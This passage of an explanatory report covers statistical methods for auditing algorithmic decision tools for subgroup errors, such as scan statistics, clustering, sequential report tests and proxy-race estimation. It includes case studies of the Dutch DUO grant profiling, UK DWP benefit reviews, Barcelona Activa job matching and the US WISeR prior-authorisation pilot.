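The benefits office could apply this to its re-reviewed flags by setting every *pᵢ* to the average error rate of 0.15 and *yᵢ* to 1 for a wrong flag. The self-employed group, with 18 errors in 40 cases, has a best-fitting *q* of 4.6 and a score of 10.2. A group with two errors in four cases has a higher error rate but scores only 1.3, because four cases provide little evidence.

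The highest score among 920,000 groups will look alarming even if the tool is equally accurate for everyone. Zhang and Neill therefore simulate outcomes assuming the predictions are right, run the whole scan on each simulated dataset, and record the top score. If only 10 of 1,000 simulations produce a top score of at least 10.2, the *p*-value is about 1%. This accounts for the size of the search because each simulated scan covers the same number of groups. Analysts can also penalize complicated groups, which makes the result easier to explain.

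Zhang and Neill tried the scan on COMPAS, a statistical score for the risk that a US defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,172 people. After adjusting for a fault in how the scores reflected previous offences, they found that the predictions were too low for men under 25 (50% predicted, 60% observed) and too high for a group of 202 women whose initial offence was a misdemeanour (38% predicted, 21% observed). The second group included women with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not those in between. This pattern has no obvious explanation and may be partly due to chance. When Zhang and Neill checked groups from several datasets against cases they had held back, the errors were in the same direction but smaller. An office should expect the same and use fresh cases to estimate the size of a cluster's errors.

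The scan found no significant racial bias in COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that the tool was more likely to mistakenly rate Black defendants as high risk. Both findings can be true because Zhang and Neill used a different measure, comparing predicted and actual rates of reoffending within each group. As Towns A and B show, two reasonable measures can give different results for the same tool.

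A moderate error can have a large effect when an agency acts only on the highest scores. In a set of credit records, the scan found 825 borrowers whose average predicted risk of serious late payment was 90%, while the actual rate was 79%. These borrowers made up 470 of the 496 people scored as the riskiest 1%. Correcting their predicted odds would have reduced that number to 286.

The main obstacle for a benefits office is getting enough cases where the right answer is known. Four hundred reviews a month are few for a search this wide, so the office would probably need to pool about a year of them.

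### Clustering software

Clustering software groups similar cases and identifies the groups with unusual results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that does this without the analyst having to name any group in advance. The tool starts with all cases in one cluster, then repeatedly takes the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most and splits it into two sets of similar cases. It keeps a split if both parts are large enough and at least one has an average no lower than the original cluster's.

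Software that searches for extreme clusters will find some even in random noise. Holstege and colleagues simulated data with no real differences between groups and still found substantial gaps in the cases used to form the clusters. The gaps disappeared on new cases. To correct this, they form clusters on 80% of the data and test them on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters. In the simulations, this kept false alarms to 5% or less but missed more of the real differences.

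With enough data, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The researchers tried the tool on a fixed-rule risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used to decide which grants to check. In one cluster, the share of students labelled high risk was only 2 percentage points lower than among other students, but the *p*-value was about 0.000002. An office should set a minimum gap size as well as a significance level.

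The Dutch test also measured who received a high-risk label rather than who received one wrongly, because the agency had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the data. It therefore looked for unequal selection, which does not always mean a cluster of errors. The software also grouped students by the same three traits that the rule used, so a cluster with many high-risk labels partly reproduced the rule. The clusters became more informative when the researchers compared them with national statistics on migration background. A benefits office that has re-reviewed cases could instead look for clusters of wrong flags, and include traits that the tool does not use.

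### Reports from residents

People affected by a tool may notice a problem before the office has reviewed enough files to find it. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing each group's share of incident reports with its share of the system's users. Self-employed people make up 10% of the benefits office's applicants but receive 30% of the wrong flags, so they may well send about 30% of the reports.

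Reports arrive one at a time, and the office will want to check the totals often. If it runs an ordinary 5% test every week, its chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. A sequential test lets the office check after every report while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

One of the tests in the paper works like a bet. Suppose the office wants an alarm if self-employed people send more than 15% of reports, which is 1.5 times their expected share. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In a simplified version, each report from a self-employed person multiplies the stake by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share is 15%, the stake does not grow on average, since 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

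To monitor 20 groups at once, the office applies the Bonferroni correction and waits until a stake reaches 400. If 30% of reports come from self-employed people, this typically takes about 85 reports, compared with 42 for a threshold of 20. The threshold is 20 times higher, but the wait only doubles because each report multiplies the stake.

Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the threshold at twice the expected share, the betting test singled out men aged 18 to 29 from 29 groups after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. This is encouraging, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The test needed more reports for mortgage refusals, using simulated reports and 115 groups. It needed about 400 to 640 on average at a threshold of 1.2 times the expected share, and thousands at 1.8 times.

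A group's share of reports depends on both how often the tool harms its members and how willing they are to report it. Suppose a group sends at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the average. An alarm at β times its expected share then means that its rate of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group is harmed at least 1.4 times as often as average. *b* cannot be estimated from the reports alone. In one mortgage simulation, where people with the weakest finances reported most, the fastest version of the test first flagged groups whose rate of harm was on average 5% above normal. The betting test was slower but found groups with a rate 71% above normal.

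For a benefits office, under-reporting is probably a bigger problem than over-reporting, since many wronged applicants never complain. If the tests raise no alarm about a group, that is therefore weak evidence that the group is safe. It is even weaker for a small group, because when two groups are equally harmed, the tests take longer to detect the harm in the smaller one.

It may help if someone other than the agency collects the reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe reporting systems run by a tool's operator, an organisation that uses it or an outside body such as a nonprofit. They also recommend deciding which patterns will lead to action. They know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

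### When the office does not record the trait

The benefits office can find the cluster of errors among self-employed people because its form includes a question about work. Many agencies do not record ethnicity, first language or disability, and some may not be allowed to.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin or concern health, with ten exceptions (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act relaxed this for bias checks. Developers and users of any AI system may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do so. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that EU data protection bodies wanted to limit the wider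 permission to cases where it was strictly necessary and the risk from bias was serious enough. The amendment was in force by 29 July 2026 (Orrick, 2026, *EU AI Act Update*). An agency whose tool only applies fixed rules may be unable to rely on the amendment, because it covers AI systems.

**Linked statistics.** A national statistics office may already hold data the agency lacks, such as ethnicity. It can match its records to the agency's cases and return only totals, so the agency never sees anyone's ethnicity. Statistics Netherlands did this for the student grants, rounding counts to the nearest ten and withholding results for groups of fewer than ten people. Rounding and withholding will hide many small communities. Because Holstege and colleagues had no individual data on migration background, they had to estimate each cluster's make-up from the totals. To study errors as well as selection,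 an agency must also supply the results of its re-reviews for matching, and it needs a legal basis for sharing them.

**Names and addresses.** US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have estimated it. A common method combines how often people with surname *s* belong to group *r* with the share of that group's whole population who live in area *g*:

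P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) P(*g* | *r*′)

where the sum covers all groups *r*′. For example, suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.2% of all Black residents and 0.05% of all white residents. The estimated chance that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 80%.

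*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked a version that also uses first names against the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. It was right for 81% of voters overall but only 65% of Black voters, and it labelled 32% of Black voters as white. Mistakes like these mix the groups and tend to shrink the measured gap in error rates. Suppose 40% of flags are wrong for one group and 10% for everyone else. If 70% of the people labelled as members of that group really are members, the group's measured error rate will be 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%, instead of 40%.

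Other errors can widen the estimated gap. In Xin and colleagues' data, average car insurance premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing alone would have reduced this to $1.71, but the estimate using inferred race was $3.42, because the method's mistakes followed neighbourhood patterns that also affected premiums. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, say that such methods generally understate gaps, and offer a correction that reduced the error by up to 84% in one test. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, address and other recorded traits are taken into account. An agency that uses inferred ethnicity should therefore check it against a sample of people whose ethnicity is known. The agency may also still be subject to the GDPR's rules on sensitive data,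 because inferring ethnicity may count as processing it.

Names and addresses are poor indicators of disability. If reviewers suspect that the tool misreads certain wording, a request for an interpreter may be a more useful indicator than inferred ethnicity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes a similar point about software that detects abusive text, whose performance may depend more on dialect than on a legally protected trait.

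**Surveys.** The office can ask a random sample of applicants about their ethnicity, language or disability, and keep the answers from the staff who decide claims. The GDPR still applies to the answers. A larger difficulty is that the people who reply may not be representative. If half the correctly flagged people in a group reply but only a quarter of those wrongly flagged, a true error rate of 45% will appear as 29%. The office can check for this by comparing the known error rates of people who replied and people who didn't, across the whole sample.

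The office can also run **seeded tests**, in which it copies an application, changes only the name, the language or a mention of disability, and runs both versions through the tool. This needs no sensitive data about real people. Tools with fixed rules need only one run per version, but generative AI needs several. The office should use a test copy of the software, since invented claims in the live system could break rules on false applications. These tests detect only a direct response to the changed detail. Swapping names would not have revealed that the Dutch student rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, because the rule used education, age and distance from parents' homes. To detect that kind of effect, the invented applications would have to reflect how people in the group live, study and work.

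## What subgroup checks found in student finance, welfare and job placement

### Dutch student grants: a fixed rule and a manual selection

Dutch students who live away from their parents currently receive about €2,300 a year more in grants than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency, DUO, used a fixed-rule risk profile to look for students who claimed the larger grant but still lived at home. The profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age, and the distance between their registered address and their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. In an example from Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), an 18-year-old vocational student living around the corner from their parents attracted attention sooner than a 22-year-old at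 a university across the country.

DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. An employee went down each region's list in order of score and followed work instructions to choose whom to check. Inspectors then visited those students at home. If DUO concluded that a student did not live at the address, it reclaimed money and could add a fine.

DUO did not record where students or their parents came from. Journalists found the problem in June 2023 by looking at court cases. In 97% of them the student had a migration background, according to Punt's *Door DUO gediscrimineerde studenten krijgen schadevergoeding tot 2.000 euro* (2026), a report by a Dutch university's news site. Court cases are a poor sample, for the same reasons that appeals are, but it was hard to attribute 97% to that alone.

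The consultancy PwC investigated first, for the education ministry. It had only migration statistics by postcode and concluded that it could not establish with full certainty that DUO had treated similar cases the same way. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's records to its own and returned totals by origin for 1,401 groups of students. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit used these totals to follow students through each step of the process. Its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) defines students as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

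| Students with a non-European migration background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Among everyone with the larger grant | 22% of 248,650 | 39% of 50,230 |
| Among those the profile rated high risk | 36% of 42,800 | 38% of 14,850 |
| Among those staff selected for a check | 63% of 2,810 | 69% of 740 |
| Among those DUO found to be misusing the grant | 86% of 1,240 | 76% of 330 |

Two of the profile's three criteria explain how it contributed to the 2014 gap. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. Students with a non-European background also more often lived close to their parents. The third criterion, age, partly offset these effects, because the profile treated young students as riskier and students with a non-European background tended to be older.

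Manual selection added more to the gap than the profile did. Imagine that staff had ignored everything except the risk category, and so had selected the same share of each origin group within it. In 2014 students with a non-European background would then have made up about 32% of those selected, up from 22% of all grant holders. Their real share was 63%. Staff were about six times as likely to select a student from this group as any other student, and the profile accounts for a factor of only 1.7. The manual step multiplied that by about 3.7. (This calculation uses Algorithm Audit's breakdown by risk category, which contains 3,180 selected students. The 2,810 in the table probably leave out visits that never took place.)

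Algorithm Audit's own headline figures are 2.0 times for the profile and 6.2 times for manual selection, both compared with students of Dutch origin. The second figure already includes the profile's effect, so multiplying the two would count that effect twice.

The reason the manual step had such a large effect is less clear. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but the question was outside its remit. One plausible cause is the work instructions, which excluded student houses from home visits and so probably protected many students of Dutch origin. Staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives, and how many people lived at an address relative to its size. Each of these could be a reasonable clue to misuse and still apply mostly to one group.

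A check on the tool alone can miss the problem, as the 2019 figures show. By then most students with the larger grant were in vocational education, because new university students had lost it in 2015. Staff selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin, although these students were only 0.9 times as likely to receive a high-risk rating from the profile. But the profile put students in an "unknown" category if it had no address for their parents, as often happens with refugees, and 71% of the students in that category had a non-European background. Among students who did receive a score, those with a non-European background were about 1.4 times as likely as everyone else to be rated high risk.

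DUO could also have misread its hit rate as proof that staff were choosing the right students to visit. In 2014 its visits led to a finding of misuse for about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background, but only 17% of the others. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking, but that doesn't explain why each visit was more likely to produce one. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected from this group, or inspectors may have accepted weaker evidence against them. Punt describes some of the evidence as flimsy and says that DUO lost a quarter of the court cases. DUO also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which avoid the effects of selection, but the samples were too small to compare misuse by origin.

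Between 79% and 85% of the students who objected to DUO's findings in the four years studied had a non-European background, but DUO upheld objections equally often for every group. An agency that monitored only how often it upheld objections from each group would have seen no difference.

Ministers apologised in March 2024, before the linked statistics were available. Once they were, NL Times reports, DUO said the distortion was "even stronger than thought" from PwC's work and stressed that it was unintended. PrivacyWeb's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria. Intent matters little, because under European law a neutral rule that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the agency can show that it is appropriate and necessary.

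In October 2024 a court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. The government then set aside €61 million to refund more than 10,000 students, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. In April 2026 it added a damages scheme that offers €2,000 to each of about 10,000 students whom DUO had fined or made to repay money, and €500 to each of 12,000 whom inspectors had visited without financial consequences. Students can ask for an individual assessment instead. The standard payments would cost about €26 million if everyone accepted them. The government has reserved €80 million, half of it for running the scheme, which may last until 2030.

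Some of the students who will receive refunds had lived at home, so the number of refunds does not show how many decisions were wrong. The minister accepts that these students will be paid too, because the way DUO selected students tainted the evidence in every case. An agency that cannot tell which of its findings are sound may have to reverse them all.

The profile ran for about 11 years before journalists exposed the pattern. The harm probably began earlier, in pilots between 2009 and 2012. Inspectors visited some 4,000 students in those pilots, and about 1,000 of them lost the larger grant. DUO plans to start a new checking process during the 2026–27 academic year. According to Punt's *Fraude met basisbeurs is te simpel* (2026), researchers commissioned by the ministry suggest relying more on prevention, such as making the lower grant the default and asking students who want the higher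 one to enter their address. In June 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

### UK benefit reviews: what a 21% hit rate leaves out

In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, and the reviews check whether a claimant's payments are correct. The model suggests which claims to examine, and staff decide what happens to each, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

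The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled claimants and claimants from outside the UK. This is a serious warning, but as with Towns A and B in the previous section, more flags in a group need not mean more wrong flags. The results of past checks could also bias the new model. If earlier tools sent more disabled claimants for review, DWP will have found more errors among them simply because it checked more of them, and a model trained on those findings could treat disability, or something correlated with it, as a sign of risk.

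DWP gives three reasons for going ahead: analytics can improve the detection of fraud and error, the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, and staff make the decisions. The savings come from the review programme as a whole, so they are not evidence that the new model selects cases better than the existing method. DUO is a strong counterexample to the third and most familiar reason. Staff there chose every student for a visit and decided every case, and the gap widened at those stages. A human decision at the end of a review also doesn't spare claimants whose payments were correct from going through the review.

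The Lab's research found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about 79 of every 100 people reviewed had to prove that their claim was correct when it already was. Critics may be right that this is evidence of needless intrusion, but a hit rate is hard to judge without several other figures.

One figure needed to interpret the 21% hit rate is the rate for randomly selected claims. If random reviews would find errors in 20% of claims, targeting has achieved almost nothing, but if they would find errors in 7%, it has tripled the yield. DWP should therefore compare the model with both random reviews and its current method over the same months. The 21% is not a measure of how well the new model works, as that model is still being trialled.

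A hit rate also treats all errors alike. A £5 overpayment counts as much as a £5,000 one, and an honest mistake counts as much as fraud. It also matters whether the count includes underpayments, since a review that finds someone is owed money helps them. And the department could raise its hit rate by reviewing only the most obvious cases, while missing more errors overall.

Two groups can have the same hit rate (the share of reviews that find an error) even when people with correct claims are reviewed far more often in one group than in the other. A table of hit rates by age or disability would not show this difference. Suppose staff review 1,000 claims from each of two groups and find errors in 21% of both. In each group, 790 people with correct claims were reviewed. If the first group contains 5,000 people with correct claims and the second 50,000, the chance of a needless review is 15.8%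 in the first and 1.6% in the second.

A higher hit rate would not show that a process is sound either. In 2014, 44% of DUO's visits led to a finding of misuse, about twice DWP's rate, but the Dutch government later had to undo the process.

DWP says that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. This concern has some merit, because a person who knew the criteria could adjust a false claim to avoid a review. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to explain gaps between groups. They could explain the Dutch gap only because they knew the three criteria and could check how each related to migration background. DWP could still publish, for each group, how many people it reviewed, how many errors it found and how many of the people reviewed had correct claims. These totals would not show anyone how to avoid selection.

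The department's permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Whether anyone can tell how it performs will depend on which of these figures DWP collects. It is unclear how long the disparities in DWP's earlier tools lasted before anybody noticed them.

### Job placement in Barcelona: a gap that disappears in the total

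Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts use TalentClue, a commercial search platform. The platform's ranking method is secret, so the agency does not know whether TalentClue uses simple word matching or something more complex. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

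The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into search terms and filters. The platform runs the search and returns a list of profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist by hand, and the employer interviews people and decides.

Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A check that compared only registrations with hires would have found no problem.

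Differences appeared in between. At the matching stage, the vacancies paired with women had minimum salaries averaging €1,147 a year less than those paired with men. Women's tendency to look for work in lower-paid sectors does not fully explain this, because the gap also existed within 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12. At the shortlisting stage, women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for the others:

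| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Spanish law has no such threshold. The salary rows need some caution because the three bands must leave out many records, presumably vacancies with no stated salary. Otherwise, the shortlisting rate for all men, 11.9%, could not be higher than the rate in every band.

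Analysts probably widened the gap between men and women in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the matched candidates but under 15% of those shortlisted, and their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, including energy. In healthcare, where women were already 71% of the matched candidates, their share rose by 5 points. In each of these sectors, shortlisting increased the share of the sex that was already in the majority. Analysts are the most likely source of these changes because they pick the shortlist by hand from the profiles that the search returns. Women's share did not change significantly in the remaining 15 sectors.

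Galdón-Clavell is more cautious and says the data are not enough to separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates. The platform may rank men higher, so that a busy analyst sees them first. It also lets analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody records when they do. The data don't include qualifications or work experience, so some of the gap could reflect differences that legitimately matter to employers. To measure how much the analysts contribute to the gap, the agency would need to keep the order in which the platform listed candidates and compare it with the shortlist, much as researchers in Allegheny County compared workers' choices with the scores on their screens.

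The apparent recovery between shortlisting and hiring is uncertain because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect outcomes from employers. The 49.8% figure may therefore be based on an incomplete record of who got a job.

The audit's findings for smaller groups vary in reliability. The widest gap between men and women was at ages 46 to 55, where 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women reached a shortlist. The gap did not grow steadily with age, since it was smaller at 36 to 45 than at 26 to 35. Only 3.5% of records for non-binary candidates led to a shortlist, but that is about 10 of 285 records. Candidates from outside the EU also appear to do badly, with 0.077% forwarded to employers compared with 0.518% of Spanish candidates. But the audit lists 242 non-EU candidates, and one person out of 242 would be 0.4%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong or refer to something else.

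Women were shortlisted less often than men, but the gap shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have narrowed the gap to about 3 points. Women's chances also improved relative to men's, for unknown reasons. Assuming similar numbers of men and women, the women's rate was roughly 70% of the men's in 2017 and 87% in 2022.

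Barcelona Activa cooperated with the audit, which recommends that the agency record search terms, standardise how analysts work and monitor results for each group. The paper reports no changes by the agency so far. The gap was widest in 2017, the first year of the data, and the audit came out nine years later.

### What each check could not see

| System | What nobody recorded or published | Question that stays open |
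|---|---|---|
| DUO | Enough random visits; reasons for each manual selection | Did misuse differ by origin, and did inspectors judge everyone by the same standard? |
| DWP | Error rates by group, including claims that nobody reviewed | Did earlier tools make more wrong flags in some groups, or find more real errors? |
| Barcelona Activa | Search terms, filters, and the profiles each search left out | Did the platform or the analyst remove women from the running? |

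Some groups could not be checked because the data left them out or counted them as part of another group. Algorithm Audit's data counted the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, so any bias against them would have made the measured gap smaller. In Barcelona, people aged 55 and over are 15.6% of the workforce but do not appear in the records. They may never have registered, or someone may have deleted their records when preparing the data. Comparing shortlisting rates could not reveal that they were missing, because they had no rate to compare. Galdón-Clavell noticed only by comparing the records with a labour force survey.

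DUO could have answered its main open question, whether grant misuse differed by students' origin, by choosing students at random for the visits it was already making. If 4% of students with a non-European background misused the grant and 2% of the others did, about 3,900 visits to randomly chosen students would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 2014 rate, that is less than a year and a half of visits. Random selection would have removed bias in who was visited but not in what inspectors concluded, so reviewers who did not know the students' origin would also have had to judge the inspectors' reports.

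## Counting delays and wrongful denials

An office can decide every application correctly and still harm people by taking two months over each one. Error rates do not capture that harm, so an agency also needs to measure how long applicants waited, how often it refused them and why, and how many gave up.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Days from the application to the day the applicant can act on the answer | Whether the clock stops while the office waits for documents |
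| Time to correction | Days from a wrong decision to the day the benefit arrives | How to treat errors that nobody has corrected yet |
| Denial rate | Denials divided by decisions | Whether a partial approval or a returned form counts as a denial |
| Procedural share | Procedural denials divided by all denials | How to code a refusal with two reasons |
| Appeal rate | Appeals divided by the denials that people could have appealed | Whether sending the same request again counts as an appeal |
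| Overturn rate | Reversals divided by appeals decided | Whether a partial reversal counts |
| Abandonment rate | Claims that applicants dropped before a final answer, divided by claims started | How long a claim must sit idle before it counts as dropped |

A wrongful denial is a refusal of someone who was eligible. None of these measures directly counts wrongful denials. That requires the blind re-review described earlier, which can still miss wrongful denials made on procedural grounds. If an eligible woman loses a benefit because she missed an interview, a reviewer who checks her file against the rules may call the refusal correct. One rough check is to count how many people refused on procedural grounds apply again within three months and succeed.

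### How averages hide long waits

Suppose the benefits office decides its 8,000 cleared applications in one day each and its 2,000 flagged ones in 30 days each. The mean is (8,000 × 1 + 2,000 × 30) / 10,000, or 6.8 days, although no applicant waited that long and then got a decision. The median is 1 day, and would still be 1 day if flagged applicants waited a year. The 90th percentile, the time within which the office decides 90% of cases, is 30 days. An office that publishes only the median could therefore hide its tool's entire effect on waiting times. It should report flagged and cleared cases separately, along with the 90th percentile and the share of cases that missed the deadline.

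The mean and median also diverge in real data. Hawaii's Medicaid agency, Med-QUEST (2026), reports a mean of 4.2 days and a median of 1 day for standard prior authorisation requests, in which a doctor asks an insurer to approve treatment in advance. Those figures would fit 10% of requests taking 33 days and the rest taking one, or 40% taking nine days and the rest taking one. A federal regulation requires insurers to publish the mean and the median, but *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, from the health policy research group KFF, lists the share of standard requests approved within seven days as an optional measure. Without a measure like this, outsiders cannot tell whether a few requests took very long or many took moderately long.

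Leaving out pending cases makes delays look shorter still. Suppose the office received 1,000 flagged applications 60 days ago and another 1,000 20 days ago. It decided 400 of each batch within 20 days and has since decided 300 more of the older batch. Of the 1,100 decided cases, 800 (73%) took 20 days or less. But those 800 are only 40% of the 2,000 applications the office received.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to study survival. It estimates the share of people still waiting after time *t* as

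S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

Here *nᵢ* is the number of people still waiting at the start of period *i* whom the office could follow through the whole period, and *dᵢ* is the number of them who get a decision during it. After 20 days, the share still waiting is 1 − 800/2,000, or 60%. Only the older batch has been in the system for 60 days. The office decided 300 of the 600 cases in that batch that were still open after 20 days, so the share still waiting after 60 days is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

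Measuring the average wait only for decided cases can also reward staff for neglecting the oldest files. The average falls while they work only on new files, then rises in the month when they finally clear the backlog.

### Why few appeals prove little

In Hawaii's figures, the agency's insurers denied 8.3% of standard requests and approved 0.1% after an appeal. If both percentages have the same denominator, they reversed about one denial in 80. The figures don't show how many patients appealed, so this low reversal rate is weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

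Appeals can be rare even when most of them succeed. A 2018 report by the US health department's inspector general found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, and that insurers reversed 75% of the appealed denials. As with veterans' appeals, neither figure measures the share of all denials that were wrong.

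KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* points out that when a denial is reversed, the insurer has eventually accepted that the care was necessary, but the patient may have received it late. An agency should therefore publish how long it takes to correct wrongful denials, along with the overturn rate.

### How WISeR works and what it pays for

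Traditional Medicare is the programme through which the US government pays doctors directly to treat people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. It rarely required prior authorisation until 2026. That January, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, such as epidural injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS assigned one technology company to each of six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

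CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A doctor sends the request and medical records to the company, or to Medicare's regional contractor, which forwards them.
2. The company uses its software and clinical staff to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. A clinician must review the request before the company refuses it.
3. The company approves the request, approves part of it, refuses it, or dismisses it as incomplete or outside the pilot. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
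4. After a refusal, the doctor can send the request again as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

Doctors may also skip the request and treat the patient first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

An appeal is possible only after Medicare has denied a claim. A doctor whose request the company refused must provide the treatment, bill for it and receive the denial before appealing. Few clinics are likely to implant a nerve stimulator on those terms. WISeR's appeal rate would probably be low even if many refusals were wrong, so CMS should count successful resubmissions as corrections too.

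The companies earn money from refusals. CMS starts with what Medicare usually spends on the treatment in that area and subtracts a discount for claims that its contractors already used to deny. It pays the company 25% of the remainder, adjusted for quality. For example, if the treatment usually costs $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the company earns 25% of $900, or $225, before any quality adjustment. It earns nothing for an approval. CMS also withholds or takes back the payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or if an appeal succeeds. If the doctor gives up, the company keeps the $225. An abandoned request therefore counts as a saving, whether or not the patient needed the treatment.

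HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that the agency's own actuary warned that companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says the design discourages wrongful denials because a company receives one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor asks, and bears the cost of handling each new request.

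Whether that works depends on how often doctors give up. Let *g* be the payment for a refusal that stands, *k* the cost of handling a resubmission, and *a* the share of wrongly refused requests that doctors drop. If every resubmission succeeds on the second attempt, the average gain from a wrong refusal is *ag* − (1 − *a*)*k*, which is positive when *a* is greater than *k*/(*g* + *k*). With *g* at $225 and *k* at $40, a company would profit from wrong refusals if doctors dropped more than about 15% of wrongly refused requests. The abandonment rate is therefore one of the most important figures for judging the pilot.

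The quality adjustment is a fairly weak deterrent. A company that scores at least 85% on accuracy, timeliness and other measures receives full payment, one that scores 60% to 84% receives 95%, and one that scores lower still receives 90%. A company that falls from the top band to the bottom loses a tenth of its income, which it could recover by raising the number of paid refusals by about 11%. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot, which would be a much stronger threat if companies expected it.

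Outsiders cannot treat a fall in spending as evidence of good decisions, because good and bad refusals both reduce spending. None of this proves that any company refuses care to make money.

### How long WISeR patients wait

CMS told members of Congress that companies' turnaround times ranged from within one day to about three days. In a letter released by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), 31 members objected that this range seemed to cover only the company's own decision. A clinic also needs a tracking number before it can submit its claim, and the guide allows a contractor's system 24 to 36 hours to create one. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the 72-hour limit applies only to the company. Requests sent through a contractor may need extra time in each direction. A patient could therefore wait noticeably longer than three days even if the company meets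 the 72-hour limit.

Dismissals can also make waits look shorter than they are. If a company dismisses a request because of an invalid patient number, the doctor has to submit a new request, and the three-day clock starts again. A patient-level measure would count the time from the first request to the first usable approval.

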